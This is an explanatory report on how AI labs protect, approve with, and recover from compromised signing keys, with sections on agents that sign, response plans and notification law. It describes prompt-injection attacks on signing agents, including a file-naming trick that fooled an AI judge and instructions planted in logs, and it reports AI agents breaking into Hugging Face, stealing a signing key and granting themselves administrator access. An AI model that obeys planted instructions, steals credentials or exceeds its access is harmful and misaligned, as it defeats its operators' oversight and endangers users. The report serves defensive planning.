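An HSM prevents copying, but the key inside it remains valuable for as long as the certificate lasts. Sigstore leaves almost nothing to copy, so a thief will go after the login instead. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out what an attacker gains at each point, and the table adds the likely remedies:

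| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| One login account | Sign whatever that account may sign | The login provider, if it has a recovery process |
| A login provider, such as Google or GitHub | Sign as anyone who logs in through it | The provider; verifiers can reject its logins in the meantime |
| Sigstore's certificate authority | Sign as anyone | Sigstore's root keyholders, who can withdraw trust in the authority |
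| Sigstore's log of signatures | Make signatures from expired certificates look valid, or deny that genuine ones exist | Sigstore's root keyholders, with difficulty if the attacker changed old entries |
| Sigstore's root | Replace all of Sigstore's services | Nobody, unless the keyholders regain control of the root |

Sigstore distributes its own keys through TUF. Its root has five keys, and three must sign any change. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the keyholders as coming from different companies and academic institutions, which makes the keys more independent than if one company held all five. If the root keyholders withdraw a service's key, they can also state when the compromise happened, so that verifiers still accept earlier signatures.

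Sigstore advises signers to use two-factor login but cannot check whether they do. It also lets automated systems log in, with no person present to provide a second factor. If OpenAI had signed with Sigstore in the workflow that ran the infected Axios library in March 2026, the malware might have requested a certificate in OpenAI's name. The certificate would have expired within minutes, but verifiers with the flaw that Chainguard disclosed in December 2026 could have kept accepting new forgeries after that.

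Sigstore suits a lab that publishes models often and monitors the log. A lab would do better to approve deployments with its own hardware keys, because otherwise someone who compromised GitHub's or Google's logins could also attack the lab's serving systems. The lab could run a private copy of Sigstore, but it would then have to protect that copy's root.

### AI agents that sign

AI agents now sign code changes, documents and software releases for the people who run them. They also read emails, web pages and files, where attackers can plant instructions. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites a case from early 2026 in which an email led a widely used agent framework to leak its private keys in under five minutes.

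Moving the key into hardware stops the agent from leaking it. But the agent can still ask the hardware to sign the wrong file, and the hardware cannot tell whether the request came from the agent's user or from a planted instruction. Sambrook and Sovio therefore put four layers of checks in front of the hardware, which forms the fifth:

1. Only registered agents can contact the signing system.
2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session, which records the user's exact request before the agent reads anything else.
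3. Fixed rules limit which tools the agent may use and how many signatures it may request. If the user already knows which file to sign, the system records the file's hash in advance and refuses to sign anything else.
4. A second AI model judges whether the signing request fits what the user asked for. Requests without a recorded hash also go to a person.
5. The hardware signs without revealing the key.

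Sambrook and Sovio tested the design by running 12 attacks four times each on each of three AI models that tend to follow planted instructions. In 108 of the 144 trials, the attack tried to get the wrong file signed. It succeeded 18 times with the hardware interface in place and the other checks switched off. In the other 36 trials, the agent had access to an ordinary key file and gave the key away 8 times. Overall, 18.1% of the attempts succeeded. With all five layers on, no attack succeeded in 144 trials, and the system did not block any legitimate task that the agents attempted.

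The recorded hash and the hardware produced that result. The AI judge was much less reliable. In a separate test, where the judge was the only defense and the user had asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, it blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a file called `appendix_b.txt`, but none of the 60 when the attacker named the file `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. The judge was given the file's name and size but not its contents.

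When a lab asks an agent to write a fix and sign it, the lab cannot record a hash in advance because the fix does not exist yet, so a person has to approve each signature. In the attack trials of this arrangement, nobody answered the approval requests, and the system blocked them when time ran out. The trials show that the system requests approval before it signs, but not that a busy engineer would spot a bad request. The prototype does not limit how many requests an engineer receives, and Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that people may start approving them without looking.

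They ran these attacks against a software imitation of an HSM, though the design also passed functional tests on a real security chip. They advise giving people and agents separate keys, because a person's ordinary tools can contact the hardware directly and skip all the checks. Separate keys also let a lab revoke an agent's key without stopping staff from signing.

### Approving deployments

A lab controls the machines that check its deployment approvals, so it can require several signatures without waiting for anyone else to change their software. No AI lab has published such a design. One that follows from the evidence above would work like this:

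1. The build system signs a record of the source code it used and the hash of the result, using a key that cannot approve anything.
2. Two people on separate computers each compare that hash with one from an independent source and approve it with their own hardware key. For a program, the source can be a second build on another machine. For a model, it can be the hash that the safety testers recorded.
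3. Serving machines run the build or model only if it has the build system's signature and valid approvals from two of three authorized people.

Without an independent hash, an intruder in the build system could get two honest people to approve a malicious file, much as SolarWinds' normal process signed altered software in 2020. Two approvers who read the hash from the same web page are not independent, and neither are two AI agents, since one planted instruction might fool both.

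McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, proposes a similar split for software packages. The publisher signs a package, the registry that distributes it adds its own signature, and the installer requires both. A thief would therefore need both keys, but McCann assumes that neither is stolen, so the proposal is not evidence about recovery.

Approvals should expire. If a lab withdraws a model after finding it dangerous, the old approval still has valid signatures, and an intruder could use it to put the model back. A lab can also make its servers refuse older versions. Qin, Luan and colleagues tested this on robot software in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) and blocked 966 of 1,000 attempts to install an old release. The other 34 exploited irregular version names, such as ones with extra spaces. The Update Framework (TUF) avoids this problem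 by numbering its files with whole numbers.

Shutting a model down should not require approval keys. Otherwise a lab that had lost two of the three keys could not remove a dangerous model until it had repaired its signing system.

### A spare key

If verifiers accept only one key and that key is compromised, its owner has to get a new public key to all of them before signing anything they will accept. Keystone could not add a new key to its existing wallets because their firmware had no room for a second one. A lab can prepare by creating a spare key and adding its public half to every verifier's list of accepted keys. After a theft, the lab can start signing with the spare immediately, and the verifiers only have to drop the old key.

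The machines that check signatures still have to stop trusting the stolen key. In Qin and colleagues' system, each robot's controller has a folder of trusted public keys, and an operator removes a signer by deleting one file. This works without a network connection, but any controller the operator misses will keep trusting the stolen key. The lab should have its servers report which keys they accept, so that it can find any that still accept the stolen one.

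If verifiers already trust a spare key, a thief can do as much damage with it as with the main key, so the lab should create it separately, on different equipment, and keep it offline at another site. With TUF, only the root role needs a spare that verifiers trust in advance, because the root keyholders can appoint a new key for any other role when needed. A 2 of 3 root threshold already includes that spare.

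The lab should also test the spare key before needing it, by signing a harmless file and checking that every type of verifier accepts the signature. The test would reveal a public key that never reached some of the servers, or a device whose PIN nobody remembers.

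## What should a response plan contain?

A response plan should state, before any incident, who may order a switch to a spare key and which machines have to change, because a spare is useful only if people know this. NIST's draft on key management (Barker and Barker, 2025) has the most specific public guidance on compromised keys. It requires an owner to stop signing with a compromised key and revoke it, and makes anyone who suspects a compromise responsible for reporting it. The draft was open for comment until February 5, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

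Two broader guides help with the rest. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers every kind of computer incident. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) covers attacks on AI systems and advises responders to revoke leaked keys. But its six sample playbooks deal with attacks such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, and the one most relevant to a stolen signing key is about the abuse of cloud credentials.

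None of these guides gives a timetable for responding to a stolen signing key. The timetable, the rule for when to revoke and the three scenarios below are inferences from the guidance and past incidents. No lab is known to have tested them.

### Preparing the plan

NIST's draft on key management calls for a written plan that staff can easily access. The plan should name whom to notify and who will carry out the recovery, explain how to get a new key, and list every key and certificate with its location. Staff may have to shut down the lab's login system during an incident, so they need a copy they can open without it.

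For a signing key, the inventory should also cover the verifiers. An entry for a model-signing key might look like this:

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the key? | In a hardware security module (HSM) at the main site, with a spare key at another site |
| Who or what can request a signature? | The release system and two named engineers |
| Who checks the signatures? | The lab's own servers and customers' model loaders |
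| What other check does a thief face? | The model hub's login for publishers |
| Who can make verifiers reject the key? | The lab for its own servers, each customer for theirs |
| How long would that take? | An hour for the lab's servers, unknown for customers |

The lab could resolve the "unknown" before an incident by asking its largest customers how they would remove a key and whom to call.

The plan also has to name who makes each decision. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and they consult legal staff and inform communications staff. A lab could divide duties the same way for its keys, but set different rules for who can order stopping and who can order revocation. Stopping is easy to reverse, so one person on call should be able to order it at any hour. Revocation is usually permanent and can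 break users' software, so a senior person should decide, with a deputy who can act if that person is asleep or under suspicion.

After its AI models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it would decide who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration when models misbehave. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The same limit would suit an unexplained signature. Pausing signing would disrupt little, because everything the lab has already signed keeps working.

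NIST recommends including suppliers in incident planning and suggests considering whether to let cloud providers contain some incidents without the customer's approval. A lab needs a named contact at each company that could block a key: Apple, the model hubs, the chip makers, and the lab's own certificate authorities and cloud hosts. It should not have to rely on a public forum, where one Intel customer asked how to recover from a stolen attestation key and got no answer.

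CoSAI recommends discussing a practice scenario every quarter. Replacing a real signing key is a better test, and a lab that follows the suggestion in NIST's draft will do this every one to three years. At each planned replacement, the lab can time the work and record every verifier that fails to accept the new key.

### Tools for the investigation

The Hugging Face break-in led to a problem that few response plans would have covered. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), responders who wanted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders first sent it to leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

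The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Running it on their own machines kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house, and the model helped the team do in hours what would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that this choice drew more attention than the attack.

Hugging Face advises other companies to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* (2026), by the security consultancy Chertoff Group, adds that teams should rehearse what to do when their AI tools refuse to help. It also reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders freer access to its models, and that Anthropic runs a similar one. Joining such a program in advance would reduce refusals,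 but the provider would still receive the evidence, which after a key theft might include the key itself.

Unlike Hugging Face, an AI lab can investigate with its own models, without the filters it applies to customers. But intruders may have reached the machines that run those models, so the lab should keep a second model on computers separate from its main systems. One reason to choose another developer's model is that in OpenAI's case the intruders were the lab's own models.

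CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI tools used for forensics, and recommends running those tools in isolation. For example, an intruder could leave instructions in a log file for the model that analyzes it. The model that reads the logs should have no access to the signing system. A lab does not need AI to compare its register of approved releases with its signing logs.

### From the first hour to the first month

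| When | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Stop signing with the key | Guidance |
| First hour | Copy logs, disks and memory before anyone cleans the machines | Guidance |
| First day | Find the earliest date on which someone else could have had the key | Inferred |
| First day | List everything signed since then and look for files nobody approved | Guidance for the list, inferred for the comparison |
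| First day | Block new use of the old key through any other check | Inferred |
| First week | Create a new key, or switch to the spare, and get verifiers to accept it | Guidance |
| First week | Re-sign genuine files and get them to users | Inferred |
| First month | Revoke the old key | Guidance for revoking, inferred for the timing |
| First month | Confirm that verifiers reject the old key, then review the response | Guidance |

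If a deployment key is compromised, a lab can finish the whole list within a day, and it should remove the old public key from its own verifiers in the first hour. The response takes longer for app-signing and model-signing keys because people outside the lab have to update.

The first two steps can conflict. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containing an attack, but an intruder could keep requesting signatures while staff make them. Disconnecting the signing system from the network stops those requests and preserves the evidence, provided nobody switches the system off or reinstalls it, since its memory may hold traces of the malware. Disconnection will not stop a thief who has already copied the key from signing with it elsewhere.

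Investigators should look beyond the key they know about. NIST warns that a superficial search of other possible targets can make an incident look smaller than it is and let it continue. If malware ran on a build machine, for example, investigators should check every key that machine could use.

Staff should create the new key on equipment that the intruder could not have reached, or they may lose it the same way. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Chertoff Group. NIST notes that the victim may even have to replace the hardware if the intruder is highly skilled and some of the intruder's methods remain unknown.

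Staff can check that the revocation worked by testing a file that verifiers should now refuse on each kind of supported device. CoSAI recommends holding the post-incident review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident.

### When to revoke

NIST's draft on key management tells owners to revoke a compromised key, but its section on compromise sets no deadline. A lab should delay revocation only while the expected harm from misuse that other checks would miss is smaller than the harm of breaking copies that would be updated if it waited. Copies that will never be updated don't count, because they will break whenever the lab revokes the key.

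The lab can make this comparison every day, starting when the replacement is available. It should wait another day if

*c* × *r* × *s* × *h* < *u* × *N* × *b*

On the left, *c* is the chance that a thief has the key, *r* is the number of people or servers a thief with the key would reach in a day, *s* is the share of those attacks that get past other checks, and *h* is the harm to each victim. On the right, *N* is the number of copies still relying on the old key, *u* is the share of those copies that update each day, and *b* is the harm of breaking one copy.

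Here are two cases with invented numbers. The harm of breaking one copy is the unit, so *b* is 1.

| | Mac app with notarization | Model loader with no second check |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on the old key at the start (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that update each day (*u*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a thief has the key (*c*) | 5% | 5% |
| Targets reached per day (*r*) | 2,000 | 20 |
| Share that get past other checks (*s*) | 5% | 100% |
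| Harm per victim (*h*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm from misuse per day | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Breakage avoided by waiting on the first day | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The lab should delay revocation for the Mac app until day 29, when the number of copies updated each day, which falls by 10% a day, drops below 5,000. Revoking then will break the about 47,000 copies that are still out of date. The lab gains nothing by delaying revocation for the model loader, so it should revoke there as soon as customers can get newly signed files.

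The model loader's figures for copies and victims are a hundredth of the app's. The only other difference is that the app must also pass a second check, notarization. A Windows app doesn't need notarization, so it is closer to the model loader.

The best time to revoke depends heavily on *c*, the probability that a thief has the key. If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that a thief has the Mac key, it should revoke after 7 days instead of 29. If it finds a forged app, *c* is 100% and it gains nothing by waiting, even for the first day. OpenAI allowed about a month before revocation after each of its two exposures in 2026. That delay is easier to defend for the first exposure than for the second, in which intruders had reached repositories that held signing keys.

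A lab can also speed up the updates. If 20% of the remaining Mac copies update each day, the lab should revoke after 17 days, and only about 23,000 copies will break. Re-signing a model is especially quick because customers can fetch a new signature without downloading the weights again.

These inputs are all guesses, and some are probably too optimistic. A thief who reads that a key will stop working in a month has a reason to use it sooner, so *r* may rise after the announcement. A skilled group might reach only 10 people a day but do 200 times as much harm to each, which gives the same result as the table's 2,000. The harm from revocation is also uncertain. CPO Magazine reported after OpenAI's first exposure that installed apps would keep working, but macOS later moved some outdated copies to the trash, so a lab should assume that every outdated copy will break.

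### A leaked model-signing key

Suppose an outsider tells a lab that its model-signing key has been in a public code repository for 12 days. (All three scenarios are invented.) The key may have been exposed for longer, because the exposure began when someone first saved it in an ordinary file.

The lab should pause new model releases and stop its servers from loading any model whose hash is not in its register of approved releases. Servers already running a genuine model can continue. The lab should also ask model hubs to freeze publishing under its name and check whether anyone has changed its files there. Publishing the hashes of its models on its website would give customers another way to check that their copies are genuine.

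The lab may have signed more than model files. CoSAI (2025) describes publishers who also sign records of which models a model was built from, or claims about its performance and compliance with rules. A thief with the key for such claims could give a tampered model a false record of safety tests. Customers whose software automatically accepts models based on signed claims should switch that feature off until they have the new key.

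The lab can resume releases when:

- it knows how the key got into the repository and has found the other copies
- the new public key it publishes matches the one its HSM reports
- every model on its download pages matches the register, and it has explained every signature made since the exposure began
- its own servers refuse files signed with the old key

This evidence covers only the lab's side. Customers may still trust the old key, so the warning should stay up as long as they use loaders that might contain that key.

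### An insider who misuses the deployment key

Suppose an employee with the right to approve deployments approves an untested model, and customers are now using it. The key is in an HSM and the employee has not copied it. The lab should start by removing the employee's access, because replacing the key would not help while the employee can use the new one too.

The plan should then pause all new deployments and go back to the last model that someone other than the employee independently checked. Every approval the employee took part in should be reviewed again. Staff still need to be able to shut models down during the pause.

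In an insider case, the incident lead should not be a close colleague of the suspect. NIST recommends telling human resources about malicious insiders and restricting access to the incident records, which may name people who did something wrong. Responders sometimes let an attacker continue in an isolated system to gather evidence, but NIST advises discussing this with the legal department first because the delay can be dangerous. The lab has a strong reason to act immediately because an untested model is in use, and the HSM's log will already show which approvals the employee made.

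The insider could also be an AI agent. On July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents stole the key that an internal server used to sign login tokens and gave themselves administrator access. The next alert in the company's timeline is from July 19. A lab that lets agents approve deployments should be able to stop every copy of an agent and cancel its credentials at once.

Deployments can restart once someone other than the suspected employee has checked every running build and model against a hash from an independent source. The HSM's settings and logs should also show that nobody exported the key. If the lab kept the key in an ordinary file instead, it should assume that the employee has a copy and replace the key. Before restarting, the lab should also require two people to approve each deployment, even if the employee turns out to have been rushing an emergency fix, because the system let one person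 deploy an untested model.

### A cloud partner's chips

Suppose a cloud company that runs a lab's models finds that a technician has extracted the attestation keys from four of its 500 servers at one site. The lab should stop releasing the keys that decrypt its weights to any of the 500, because the technician may have opened others.

The lab should also stop the servers there that are already running its models, because the thief had physical access to them. Sakurai explains that the known attacks expose the contents of protected memory, which holds the decrypted weights and customers' prompts. If the thief had instead forged reports on a machine elsewhere, those servers could have kept running. Servers at other companies can keep running if the lab accepts reports only from chips on its own list. Removing the four chips from that list blocks the stolen keys wherever the thief tries them.

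The lab should do this itself rather than wait for the chip maker to revoke the four certificates. The cloud company could also withdraw its endorsement of the machines, but the lab should not rely on that alone because the company employed the technician.

The lab's record of key releases shows which weights went to the site. The lab should treat any weights that were there during the technician's employment as possibly stolen, and encrypt its stored copies with a new key.

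A report that a server is fully patched is not enough to justify a restart, because these attacks also work on patched machines. AMD offers each cloud company its own certified signing key, so a report can show which company's machines it came from. This helps against an attacker using their own server, but it does not show whether the company's staff have opened the machine.

The lab therefore needs evidence about the building and the people in it:

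- access records and camera footage that account for everyone who could have opened a server
- an inspection of the servers by someone from outside the company, looking for added hardware
- removal of the four servers from the lab's list, with a test that its key service now refuses their reports

The lab can begin by running models whose weights are already public on the company's servers and watch for problems before it sends anything secret. If the company cannot account for who opened those servers, the lab should run its secret models somewhere else.

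## Who must be told, and how soon?

A lab whose key is compromised may have to report to several authorities while its staff are still working out what happened. Most reporting rules depend on the consequences, such as an injury or a large financial effect, so a compromised key alone often doesn't trigger them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the main exception.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the thresholds for notification. In the first, malware ran on the machine that signs a lab's desktop app. It could have copied the signing key, but the lab has found no forged app. In the second, a technician at a cloud company extracted the attestation key from a server that runs the lab's models, and nobody knows whether any weights or customer data leaked.

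| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting a product's security, or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, since September 11, 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector, such as a cloud host | 24 hours | National authority or response team | Yes, through national laws |
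| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A model's involvement led to serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Yes, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency for imminent danger | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
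| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable public safety agency for imminent danger | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material | 4 business days after that judgment | Investors, through a public filing | Yes |

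The likely answers for the two cases are inferences from the wording:

| Rule | Signing key exposed, no misuse found | Attestation key extracted at a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The lab probably has to report | The chip maker may have to report |
| NIS2 | Probably no report | The host may have to report |
| Code of Practice | No report, unless an AI model took the key | No report, unless a serious breach such as weight theft follows |
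| SB 53 and RAISE | No report | No report |
| US securities rules | Only if material | Only if material to the host or chip maker |

### The exposed signing key

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it will apply from December 2027, but its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. These duties also cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

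Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced on the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, treats an incident as severe if it is "capable of leading to the introduction or execution of malicious code" on a user's systems. A thief with an app-signing key could introduce such code, so the lab would probably have to report the theft even without any sign of misuse. CRA Compliance Hub's *Severe incident having an impact on the security of a product* lists a compromise of signing infrastructure as an example. The example is the website's own, but it fits the law's wording.

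The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. The technology company Star summarizes the Commission's guidance as requiring "a reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment. If the lab had to be certain that someone had copied the key, the 24 hours might never start. The safer reading is that they start once the lab is reasonably sure the malware could reach the key, because the law covers incidents that could cause harm, even if they haven't.

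Suppose a lab learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that the key that signs its app has been compromised. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it must send an early warning, which need only state whether it suspects a malicious act and in which EU countries it knows the app is available. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it must describe the incident, give a first assessment and list what it and its users can do. A final report with the likely root cause is due within a month of Thursday's notice. The lab must also inform affected users, though EU law doesn't say within how many hours. If the lab is too slow, the national response team may tell users itself.

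OpenAI made both of its 2026 announcements before these duties began, but Keystone's came after. Keystone discovered on October 20, 2026, that an attacker had the key for its hardware wallets, and it told customers on October 26. If it sells the wallets in the EU, it probably owed the authorities an early warning by October 21.

The CRA does not cover all of a lab's products. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance generally excludes software that users only reach remotely, such as a chatbot on a website. An installed app is covered, as are any servers that the manufacturer designed for it and that it needs to work. Model files are harder to classify because the law defines software as computer code, which describes an app better than a file of weights. Free open-source software is also usually exempt unless its publisher uses it to make money in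 another way. A lab that lost the key for signing freely downloadable models might therefore have no duty to tell anyone.

### Why the AI laws miss it

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. The Code's security chapter (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. But the duty applies only if the involvement of the company's model led to the breach, directly or indirectly. A breach in which malware in a software library copies a signing key does not meet that test. A breach might meet it if one of the lab's own AI agents stole the key, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents stole a token-signing key. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves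 the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

California's threshold is much higher. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intruder used a forged attestation to copy all of a lab's weights and no one was hurt, the lab would not have to report it under that clause. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. One clause requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that stole a deployment key and hid the theft might qualify under this clause.

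New York copied these definitions, so its shorter deadline of 72 hours will make no difference when a key is lost. But both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the bill on the New York State Senate website, failing to follow the framework is a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a lab promised in its framework to report compromised keys, New York could enforce that promise from January.

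US securities rules apply only to public companies, so a private lab has no duty under them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a public company's Item 1.05 Form 8-K is due four business days after it finds the incident material. A compromised signing key that nobody has misused may look immaterial, but a company should not judge materiality by revenue alone. Investors in eMudhra, which is not subject to this rule, reacted far more strongly than its small revenue from certificates would suggest.

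### The attestation key at a supplier

In the second case, the processor is the chip maker's product, so the CRA requires the chip maker to report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, according to the 2026 EU act reprinted by Springlex (2026). A technician who secretly opened the employer's server fits this description. The publication of TEE.fail would not by itself have triggered a report, because the researchers broke into their own machines. Someone who buys a server and extracts its key at home also owns the system, and might fall outside the definition until they use a forged attestation report against somebody else's service. The chip maker could also argue that the technician exploited no vulnerability, because its security guarantees excluded physical attacks.

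The chip maker must first learn of the theft. The CRA allows anyone to report an exploited vulnerability voluntarily, and the response team must then inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

The cloud host's duties come from NIS2. The directive's detailed rules, reprinted by Springlex (2024), treat malicious and unauthorized access as significant if it could cause "severe operational disruption", but copying a key doesn't disrupt operations. Another criterion covers the theft of trade secrets, but only the reporting company's own, and the weights on the host's servers belong to the lab. The host would also have to check the criteria for its type of company, which may still require a report.

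The lab itself might have to report under the CRA if its installed app depends on the servers, because a false attestation can expose users' data. A lab that offered the same model only through a website probably would not have to.

These rules mostly direct reports to governments. The CRA also obliges a chip maker to inform affected users of a severe incident or exploited vulnerability, but the most obvious user of a server processor is the cloud host. The notice may therefore not reach the lab or the lab's customers. The lab needs a contract term requiring the host to notify it within 24 hours of suspecting that someone could have opened a server or used a key without permission. A term based on proven data loss would leave the same gap as the laws. The notice should identify the chips and the earliest possible date of the theft. Customers who send confidential prompts need the same promise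 from the lab.

### Certificate authorities answer in public

Certificate authorities have to explain their failures on Mozilla's public tracker even when nobody has suffered harm. DigiCert's missing underscore in 2024 and GoDaddy's wrong policy links in 2026 both led to public incident reports. California and New York exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public records laws. Each will publish only anonymized annual totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act go to response teams, which may inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so.

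Public reporting of a key compromise lets other companies check whether they have made the same mistake. It also lets outsiders challenge a wrong answer, as they did when eMudhra claimed that eight of its authorities were unaffected. Public reporting can still miss things, as it did when eMudhra reported its faulty signatures in June 2025.

Confidential reporting suits the first days better than public reporting, since a lab may not yet have fixed the weakness the intruder used. The lab could send a private warning first and publish an account once verifiers reject the old key. Labs have no equivalent of the browsers' root programs, but large customers and model hubs could make that public account a condition of doing business.

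### Tell people now, or wait?

Early notice lets people protect themselves and lets outsiders look for misuse. If DigiNotar had told the browser makers when it discovered the intrusion into its systems in July 2011, they could have stopped trusting its certificates before the interception in Iran began in August.

One reason to wait is that a notice also reaches the thief, who may then use the key sooner or destroy evidence. Another is that users may have nothing safe to switch to if no replacement is ready. The browsers' handling of eMudhra's weak keys supports a short delay. Google and Mozilla published the details only after Chrome and Firefox had blocked the keys, so those browsers' users were safe when people began trying to use the keys. People running software without the block were not safe, but an earlier warning would have helped them only if they could have acted on it before an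 attacker did.

Delaying public disclosure is justified while someone is doing specific work that publicity would spoil, such as installing a block or removing an intruder from the network. Delay is harder to justify if the thief has already copied the key, because the lab cannot watch a computer it does not control. On the first day, a lab should tell the companies that can block the key. It should tell users as soon as a block or a replacement is in place. If neither is possible within a few days, it should warn users anyway, because they can at least stop installing new files.

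Uncertainty is a weak reason to wait, because companies can correct an early notice. Under US securities rules, a company can voluntarily disclose an incident under Item 8.01 before deciding whether it is material, as Loeb & Loeb explains. River Financial Corp, for example, filed a notice on June 25, 2026, and amended it three times over the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. Labs that fear a report will count against them also have some protection. The CRA rules out increased liability for the mere act of reporting, and the Code of Practice does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

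The CRA also lets response teams delay sharing a report with their counterparts in other countries if they have justified security grounds. The manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline still applies.

### Customers who keep sending data

Customers who rely on attestation have the strongest claim to early notice. A forged report passes their software's checks, so they will keep sending confidential prompts until someone tells them to stop. They cannot take back a prompt once an attacker has read it.

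The lab can protect customers before it announces anything by moving their traffic to servers the technician could not have reached. This removes most of the reason to hurry the announcement and gives the host a few hours to secure the building without alerting the technician. If the lab has nowhere to move the traffic, it should tell customers immediately and let them decide whether to keep using the service. A company sending medical records may stop at once, while one summarizing public documents may carry on.

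Customers whose prompts passed through the affected servers still need to be told, even if their traffic has since moved elsewhere. Some will have sent other people's personal data and may have to issue their own notices under the EU's data protection law, so they also need to know the dates and the site.

The CRA suggests giving users information in a form that software can process, where appropriate. For attestation, the lab could publish a list of chips to reject, which customers' verifiers would download and apply automatically. The lab should sign the list with a key that was never on the affected machines, or the thief could publish a false list.
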